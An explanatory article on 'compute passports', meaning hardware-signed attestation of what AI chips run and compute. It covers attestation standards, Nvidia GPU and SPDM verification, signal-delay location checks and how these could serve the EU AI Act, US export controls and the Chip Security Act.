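# Compute passports: hardware attestation of what AI chips are used for, and its integration with hardware security modules

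## What a compute passport is

A compute passport is a signed record of which AI chips ran, in what state and for what kind of work. Keys inside the hardware produce the signatures, so outsiders such as a regulator, a customer or another party to a treaty can check the record without taking the word of the company that runs the chips. No one sells a complete compute passport yet and no law requires one, but several of its parts are already in use in data centres.

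Compute passports address a problem that arose when governments started to regulate AI by the amount of computation behind it. This is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up AI training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs from October 2023 until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the three approaches and found that all of them depend on self-reported figures. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every training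 run it should have.

An invented cluster gives a sense of the room this leaves. Suppose an operator, the party that physically runs the hardware, has 4,096 accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. Each peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and averages 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster performs

4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

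That much compute could train one model above the European threshold, or a dozen models of 10²⁴ FLOP each, well below it. The chip count and electricity bill could be much the same in both cases, and a regulator who receives a report of a dozen small models has little other evidence to check it against.

"Compute passport" is not a settled technical term. Two proposals come closest to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes workload certificates, with which chips would confirm how they produced their results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "receipts" that would record what data a chip processed and how. The company Lucid Computing has a product with a similar name, which its *AI Passports* describes as a certificate that one AI application runs in a secure environment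 with safety monitors switched on. The certificate does not cover what the rest of the data centre is doing.

### The cryptography and the hardware

All of these schemes use the same few tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the common SHA-256 function. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. When a machine hashes its own firmware or software and records the result, that hash is called a measurement. The hash that an approved version should produce is the reference value. If the two match, the machine has loaded the approved file, bit for bit, but the match doesn't show that the file deserved approval. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the main attestation standards, argues in *Attestation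 in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to an audit or something equally real.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from that key and the message (in practice, the message's hash), and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the message. The check fails if the message has been altered. A successful check shows that the private key was used to sign the message, but not that the message is true, so a device with faulty or malicious firmware can produce a valid signature on a false statement.

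The checker still needs to know whose public key it has. It learns this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates can form a chain, in which the chip maker's root key signs an intermediate key and the intermediate key signs an individual chip's key. A checker that stores only the maker's root public key can use this chain to verify the key of a chip it has never encountered.

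A signature stays valid as a report ages, so an operator could record a clean report in January and replay it in March. To prevent this, the checker usually sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in what it signs. The nonce proves that the device signed after the checker chose the number. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) explains that it does not prove the facts in the report are equally recent, since a device may sign today a measurement that it took at start-up and stored. This is a gap for a passport meant to cover 90 days of work, because a nonce sent on the last day shows that the signature is recent but not when the measurements were taken.

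Something must also take the first measurement. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory. That code and its keys are the root of trust, and every later check depends on them. To judge whether they are sound, outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance and whatever inspection the manufacturer permits.

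Three kinds of protected hardware come up again and again, and most people use all of them without noticing.

- A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that belongs to one machine, where it stores keys and boot measurements. Windows uses it for BitLocker disk encryption, as Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* explains, so that a thief who steals a laptop cannot easily read its drive.
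- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area whose code and data the machine's ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. Phones use one for mobile payments and for processing fingerprints, two of the uses listed in Android's *Trusty TEE*. In data centres the same idea goes by the name of confidential computing, and it now extends from the CPU to some accelerators.
- A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps cryptographic keys and carries out operations with them, normally without letting the keys out. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* collects the official American definitions. Banks depend on these devices: the payment card industry has its own security standard, PCI SSC's *PTS Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, for those that protect transactions and personalise cards.

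### Attester, verifier and relying party

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its own identity and state, which someone elsewhere can check. In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published an attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues to give the field a common vocabulary. The document is informational and does not prescribe a particular protocol.

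The architecture has three main roles. The attester, usually a device, produces raw signed data called evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence using reference values and the manufacturer's endorsement of the device, then signs and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result. Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* gives an example of evidence, a downloadable bundle containing a signed hardware quote, the certificates from the chip up to the vendor's root, the nonce and a set of software hashes.

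The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so they can reach different decisions about the same chip. A verifier might correctly find that a chip is genuine and its firmware approved, while a regulator, as the relying party, rejects the chip because that firmware version keeps no activity log. One organisation may also hold several roles. If the chip maker endorses the hardware, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, the regulator is relying on a single company.

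Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the device obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party, as a traveller gets a passport from an agency and shows it at an immigration desk. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the device's evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as a voluntary organisation asks the police about an applicant.

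For example, under the passport model, the operator of the 4,096-accelerator cluster sends the chips' evidence to a verifier on Monday and gets back a signed result. The operator shows this result to a regulator on Wednesday and a customer on Friday, neither of whom handles the evidence. Under the background-check model, the regulator requests the evidence from the cluster on Wednesday, passes it unopened to the verifier and waits for the result.

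The passport model discloses less because the evidence, which can contain sensitive details of the system, goes only to the verifier. It is also simpler for the regulator, who needs to trust only one key and read one format, whichever company made the chips. But a result can be out of date within days. Lucid sets its passports to expire after 30 days by default and notes that a shorter period means fresher attestations and more frequent renewals. The operator also chooses what to present, so the regulator has to check for missing passports. In the background-check model, the regulator chooses when to check, but it also receives the operator's evidence. Despite its name, a compute passport could use either model.

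Most of the uses that the IETF document lists are meant to guard against a compromised machine. A bank's system, for instance, might refuse to deal with another that is not in a known good state. A compute passport is meant to guard against the operator, who owns the chips, has them in a locked building and may have reason to misreport. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this case, noting that the owner of a device often must not be able to modify the part that attests or extract its keys. Stopping a determined owner from doing so is much harder than keeping out malware.

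### Four questions about a chip

People discussing chip attestation tend to conflate four questions: whether the chip is genuine, where it is, what firmware it runs, and what it is computing.

Attestation today covers whether a chip is genuine and which firmware it loaded. A certificate chain ties the chip's key to its maker, and measurements identify the firmware. Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation is often done solely to get reliable information about a device's type and its firmware or software.

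Verifying a chip's location requires more than a signature, since a signature looks the same whichever country it was made in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location verification as a separate mechanism, which chip owners could use to show that their hardware has not gone to buyers under export restrictions. According to the Trusted Computing Group, cloud companies already check whether a device is in the data centre where it belongs. They can do this because they control their own suppliers and installation, but their inventory is of little use to an outsider who doubts the operator.

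The hardest thing to establish is what the chip is computing. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Approved firmware will run either. Measuring the software that runs on top of the firmware helps somewhat, but a general-purpose training program has the same hash regardless of what data it is later given or how long it runs. Today's attestation could show a regulator that the hypothetical cluster has 4,096 genuine accelerators with approved firmware, but not whether they had trained a dozen small models or a single large one.

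### How the idea developed

In March 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard, published an early and fairly complete plan for answering that last question. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems and conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

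*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report for policymakers by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separated verification, in which a chip's user makes checkable claims about its use, from operating licences, without which a chip would stop working. A compute passport is a form of verification. CNAS found that much of the required functionality was already on the market. For example, iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But CNAS cautioned that commercial versions of these features rarely have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately.

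The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal began closer to licensing. David "davidad" Dalrymple's original concept was a chip that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself and report nothing to anyone. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, partly because a chip cannot detect malicious intent. They kept the hardware, an auxiliary "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in and out, but put more weight on using it only for verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a version that is very nearly a compute passport. In this version, the most modest, the processor only signs a certificate that a guarantee has been met, and the owner decides whether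 to use it as proof.

RAND, the American research institute, reached a similar idea by studying treaties. Its July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues included chip-based certificates among six largely independent layers of verification, alongside measures such as network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They mention an open-source tool that already does a limited version of the job, but say the security features of current and next-generation AI chips appear unlikely to be robust. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised against using AICert, a tool from the company Mithril Security, in production because it was still under development in August 2025.

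Products have appeared more slowly than proposals. In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and judged that those most needed for verifying treaties were also the least mature. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) considered certificates that would tie each output of a model to its input, its weights and the secure environment that produced it. It found no vendor selling them directly and rated them as still requiring research and development. Some researchers would rather rely less on the chip. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that can in principle use off-the-shelf components with existing AI hardware. The system doesn't need chips that both sides trust, and it never relies on hardware signing keys as the only defence against tampering.

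## Deciding what the passport must state

The contents of a compute passport depend on the rule it serves. A European regulator who wants to know how much computation went into a model has little use for the chips' location, while an American export official needs the location and may not care about the total computation. Each extra field requires the operator to prove more and reveals more to outsiders, so it makes sense to include only what a decision under the rule depends on.

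*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorts the checks on exported chips into three groups. End-location checks establish that a chip is where it is allowed to be, end-user checks establish that a legitimate party has it, and end-use checks establish that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose. The table below divides these into eight claims and adds some that matter outside export control. The last column assumes an operator who may cheat.

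| Claim | Who would need it | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Export officials, and anyone relying on the other claims | Feasible now, with a key that the chip maker has certified |
| Location | Export officials | Feasible to within a region, by signal delay or inspection |
| Cluster size | Export officials, treaty inspectors | Moderate: listed chips can sign, but the list may leave some out |
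| Amount of computation | EU regulators, treaty inspectors | Hard: someone must account for all the chips' time |
| Training or inference | EU regulators, treaty inspectors | Hard: the same chips and firmware do both |
| Model hash | EU regulators, the model's users | Easy to compute, hard to tie to the work the chips did |
| Test passed | Safety regulators, customers | Easy for a tester to sign, hard to show that the tested model is the one running |
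| Customer | Export officials | Mostly a matter of company records, which no chip can check |

### A total for each model

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator therefore needs a running total for each model across all the sites where it is trained. If the example cluster worked on a single model, the total would pass 10²⁵ on the 71st day. But if two clusters shared the training and each contributed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, yet neither operator's records would show a model above the threshold.

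Training changes a model's weights at every step, so each saved copy has a different hash, and a hash alone can't be used to track the model over time. The passport also needs a lasting name for the model, along with the hashes of its weights at the start and end of the period and the total compute carried over from earlier work.

Labelling each job as training or inference would not be enough either. Recital 111 of the Act counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. Generating synthetic data is technically inference, since a finished model produces text and its weights don't change. A regulator who added up only the jobs labelled "training" would miss this computation.

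### Where the chip is and who has it

American export controls depend on both location and end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies from certain countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A passport that gave only a chip's location could therefore make an unlawful sale to a Chinese company's European subsidiary look legitimate.

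Some chips, conversely, may be in China lawfully. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export certain chips there, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, checks on the customer and safeguards against remote access. The passport for such a chip would also need to cite the licence.

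### Who is renting the chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often get around these controls by renting chips through the cloud. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity this way. Data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

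A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

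TPP is a measure of speed. To calculate it, export officials multiply a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the example accelerators reach their peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of

1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

and the whole cluster has 4,096 × 16,000 = 65,536,000. The threshold corresponds to 750 chips, less than a fifth of the cluster.

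This makes the American figure quite different from the European one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 of the chips for one day. It has access to 16,000,000 TPP, which is above the American threshold, but at 40 per cent of peak the chips would perform only about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, a third of one per cent of the European figure. A passport that reported only total computation would not show that the rental exceeded the American threshold, so it also has to state the greatest capacity each customer had at any one time.

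Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator could not avoid the rule by giving a customer 500 chips at each of two such sites.

Customers also change after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the requirement to data centres that start serving such companies later, and gives those already serving them 90 days to obtain a licence. A certificate issued at installation would not record these changes, so the passport needs a customer history for the period it covers.

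Chips can contribute only part of that history. An accelerator could sign a statement that a job ran under a particular customer's key, but it cannot determine who owns the customer. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which requires people to read company registers and contracts. The passport can record the result and who vouches for it.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator who relies on this exemption is making an end-use claim about what the chips compute. Proof of the chips' location and the customer's name would not show whether that claim is true.

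The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The passport for a cluster in one of those countries therefore also needs a field for where the operator is headquartered.

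### The Chip Security Act

None of these rules requires the chip itself to supply evidence. The *Chip Security Act*, an anti-smuggling bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would bring American law closer to doing so. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, advanced chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

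Despite its name, a "chip security mechanism" need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of a replacement text, offered a menu:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic certifications by an American company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, provided that it keeps continuous and secure control of them
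- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted "landmark" server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that kept audits among the options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text and compares it with the original. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment, up from 180 days, to require a mechanism on exported chips and to issue a rule on reporting. If a mechanism then failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair it before they had to tell BIS.

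In a second stage, the March text gives the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms, up from one in the original, and then up to two more years to require any it finds appropriate. It also replaces "shall" with "may" for imposing them, so stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman also points out that the March text allows but does not require the department to record every exported chip's location and end user. Such a register would help anyone checking a passport by showing which chips ought to have one.

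The bill's sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed an amendment that would begin with an assessment of mechanisms for detecting whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The word "accessed" could extend the assessment from stolen chips to rented ones. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the measure was due to enter the Senate's defence bill with two other China chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

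The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that the bill would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. Lawmakers had repeatedly revised the tracking measure by then, so the March deadlines reflect what the committee wanted and may differ from those in the December bill.

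The Chip Security Act would not produce a full compute passport. It "verifies where chips are, not what they compute", according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and one of the Act's main supporters. A chip that passed every location check could be training a model of any size for any purpose.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The location check, one of the bill's options, works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres and the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit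 would be 300 kilometres.

Suppose the server is in Singapore, some 2,000 kilometres from southern China. A chip in China would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply, and about 20 over fibre. A 2-millisecond reply rules China out without showing which building the chip is in.

An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond this limit. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is congested. Several servers can narrow down the area if some are close enough to get fast replies. The CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). For a single server to establish that radius over fibre, the round trip, including the chip's signing time, would have to take no more than about 0.8 milliseconds.

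The signature ties the reply to a particular chip. Without it, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer for an accelerator in another country. Because the reply must be signed, that computer has to forward each nonce to the accelerator and wait, and the delay shows that the accelerator is not nearby. This protection fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's private key, because the nearby computer could then sign the replies itself.

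IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this approach the most promising for export control. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS also found that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap. The passport may not need high precision. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove only that a chip is not in China, and a passport could state that without giving an address.

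### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the present system cannot keep up with smuggling. An AI chip sold abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each step. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and argues that BIS cannot cope with diversion on that scale. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. These totals are uncertain because researchers must infer undetected smuggling from known cases.

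The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also said that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" and that many data centres have no outside network connection, so chips there could not answer a ping. The CAIS Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a technology at global scale before deploying it, that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that isolated sites could use audits or company certifications.

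Nvidia is a member of the association, but its representatives seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that they responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that, according to Foster, they put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is weak evidence because it rests on the recollection of one lawmaker, who supports the bill. However, Nvidia has announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

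*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers a more independent assessment. It compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. GPS and the other methods were not secure enough, and some had further faults.

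The CSET team then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But Feldgoise said pings have serious limitations, and CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a few physical inspections. Inspectors can check on a chip in person when it stops answering pings.

CSET's work makes it hard to defend calling the basic technique "infeasible." "Untested" is fairer, since a prototype on a cooperative owner's chip gives little evidence of how well the method would withstand smugglers or how many false alarms it would raise across a large fleet. The inspections have weaknesses too. Rehman objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived.

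CSIS asked whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement. CSET answers more modestly than some supporters, saying that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. An export official would still have to follow up the leads. The added costs could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

### A minimal field list

Suppose the example cluster is in Malaysia and belongs to an American company. For 90 days the operator uses 3,072 accelerators to train its own model, Model A, which it intends to sell in Europe. It rents the other 1,024 to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, which says that it runs a recommender system. A passport that served both the AI Act and the American export rules would need roughly these fields:

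| Field | Entry for the example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Start and end dates, 90 days apart | Dated reports from the chips |
| Operator | Legal name; US headquarters; any export licences | Company and licence records |
| Chips | 4,096 identifiers, with firmware hashes | The chips' own signatures |
| Location | Malaysia, with the method and date of each check | Signal delay or an inspector's report |
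| Capacity | 65,536,000 TPP; no linked data centres | Chip list, plus the operator's word on links |
| Customer | Singaporean company, Chinese parent; at most 1,024 chips, or 16,384,000 TPP | The operator's ownership checks and rental records |
| Customer's use | Recommender system | Evidence about the workload |
| Model | Model A, with starting and final hashes; 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP this period and 1.0 × 10²⁴ carried over | Evidence about the workload, plus the earlier passport |
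| Other use | None declared | A check that the declared jobs account for all chip time |

The list leaves out the training data, the model's design, its test results and the building's coordinates, because neither the European threshold nor the American licence test depends on them. A different rule could require any of these.

The chip list and the location are the easiest entries to prove in this example, but they aren't enough to determine which rules apply. Model A's total of 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP crosses the European threshold only because it includes computation carried over from another site. The Chinese-owned customer has more capacity than the American threshold allows without a licence, so the rental is lawful only if the exemption applies. That depends on whether the 1,024 chips actually ran a recommender system.

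## Proving which chip it is and what firmware it runs

The example passport lists 4,096 chips with their firmware hashes, and each chip's signature is the evidence for its entry. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already produce such signatures. Nvidia documents the process only in outline, so much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They traced the process on an H100 by instrumenting Nvidia's open-source driver code and comparing what they saw with patents and talks. Some of their account is inference because the GPU's firmware is closed. Nvidia's patents and a conference talk differ on which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation report.

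### From a fused key to a signed report

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique private key in its fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that nobody can reset. Only a security processor on the chip can read this key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, and the key pair serves as the chip's permanent identity.

When the GPU starts, a process called secure boot checks the signature on each piece of firmware before it runs, which stops the GPU from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed. Code in read-only memory checks the firmware of the first security processor, and on some boards a separate controller chip checks it too. The first security processor then checks the first code for the GPU's system processor, which checks the larger program that manages the rest of the chip.

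An outsider cannot tell from secure boot which firmware version the GPU loaded. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, points out that an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Anyone who controls the server can also change the GPU's security settings. With measured boot, the chip records hashes of its firmware and configuration and includes them in its report, so an outsider can check both.

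The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and certain firmware measurements. A change in that firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

To check one of the example cluster's chips, a verifier would go through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the individual chip, Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root key. The first two come from the GPU and the others from the driver.
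2. It discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a tampered driver could supply a false root with a consistent set of false certificates beneath it.
3. It checks each signature up to the root and asks Nvidia's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
4. It sends a 256-bit nonce and requests a report.
5. It checks the report's signature and confirms that the report contains the nonce.
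6. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the report's measurements. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start giving it work.

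### The services behind the check

Nvidia runs three online services for this procedure. One supplies the reference values, another reports whether certificates are still valid, and the third, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, acts as a verifier for customers who do not want to do the comparison themselves.

A regulator could run its own verifier, but it would still depend on Nvidia. Intel (2026) offers a local verifier for its Trust Authority service, which checks CPUs and GPUs together. The local verifier replaces the call to Nvidia's verifier but still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. However, an independent verifier can be stricter than Nvidia's, for example by refusing a firmware version that Nvidia still accepts.

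The revocation check is important because a GPU's certificate can be valid almost indefinitely. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027. If someone stole that GPU's key, verifiers would keep accepting it until Nvidia revoked the certificate.

### SPDM and its signatures

The device and the party questioning it need a common format for their messages. Nvidia uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. Nvidia (2025) lists the SPDM 1.1 commands that its network and switch devices support. The first few settle the protocol version, the device's capabilities and the algorithms. Three others do most of the work:

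- GET_CERTIFICATE retrieves the certificate chain. A device can store several chains in numbered slots, and Nvidia's is in slot 0.
- CHALLENGE sends a nonce, and the device signs a record of the exchange that includes it. This proves that the device has the private key and not merely a copy of someone else's certificate, which is public.
- GET_MEASUREMENTS sends another nonce and asks for one or all of the device's measurements, which the device returns with a signature.

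The devices use SHA-384 for hashes and the P-384 curve for signatures. SHA-384 works like the SHA-256 function described earlier but produces 384 bits. Finding two files with the same SHA-384 hash by trial and error would take about 2¹⁹² attempts.

P-384 is an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone uses the same starting point, G. The device's private key is a large secret number d, and its public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover d from Q in a practical amount of time.

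To sign a message with hash z, the device picks a random number k, which it must keep secret and never reuse. It then computes two numbers:

r = the horizontal coordinate of kG

s = (z + rd) / k

All the arithmetic is modulo n, a fixed number that belongs to the curve. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier, who knows z and Q but not d or k, computes the point

(z/s)G + (r/s)Q = ((z + rd)/s)G = kG

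and checks that its horizontal coordinate is r. If anyone has changed a single bit of the report, z is different, the calculation leads to another point and the check fails.

### The rest of the machine

The server's CPU sends the GPU its code and data, so a compromised machine may control a genuine GPU with approved firmware. Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted execution environment. Nvidia's confidential computing mode needs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's own operating system cannot read it. Intel and AMD both make CPUs that can do this. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and can configure the GPU without restriction. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, so the verifier needs a report from the CPU as well.

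The switches that carry data between GPUs have firmware of their own. Nvidia documents which parts of the switch tray in a GB200 system produce signed measurements:

| Part that signs | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the programmable logic chip (FPGA) | The chip's configuration | SPDM |
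| Root of trust for the tray's CPU | The firmware that starts the CPU | SPDM |
| Root of trust for each switch chip | The switch chip's firmware | SPDM |
| TPM | The operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings | Signed TPM report |

All of them use SHA-384 and P-384. The tray has two switch chips, so a full check involves six signers, not counting the GPUs. Nvidia has also added SPDM attestation to several network products, including its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards.

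An outside verifier receives reports from the roots of trust through the operator's systems. The tray's management controller gathers and forwards the SPDM reports, and the switch's operating system forwards the TPM's report. These systems can withhold a report but cannot forge one, because they don't have the signing keys. In one of Nvidia's interfaces the nonce is optional, and the management controller generates one if the verifier doesn't supply it. A regulator should always supply its own nonce, because otherwise it has no proof that the report is new.

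### Binding the reports together

An operator could send a genuine CPU report from one server and a genuine GPU report from another. Both would pass every check, yet together they would describe a machine that does not exist. Composite attestation is meant to prevent this by combining evidence from several parts and showing that the parts belong to the same machine.

Intel's service accepts evidence from a confidential virtual machine and up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a single signed result. With eight GPUs per server, the example cluster would need 512 requests. In Intel's sample result, every GPU report contains the same nonce, which ties the reports to one request. But a nonce can be sent over a network, so a shared nonce does not by itself prove that the parts are in the same server.

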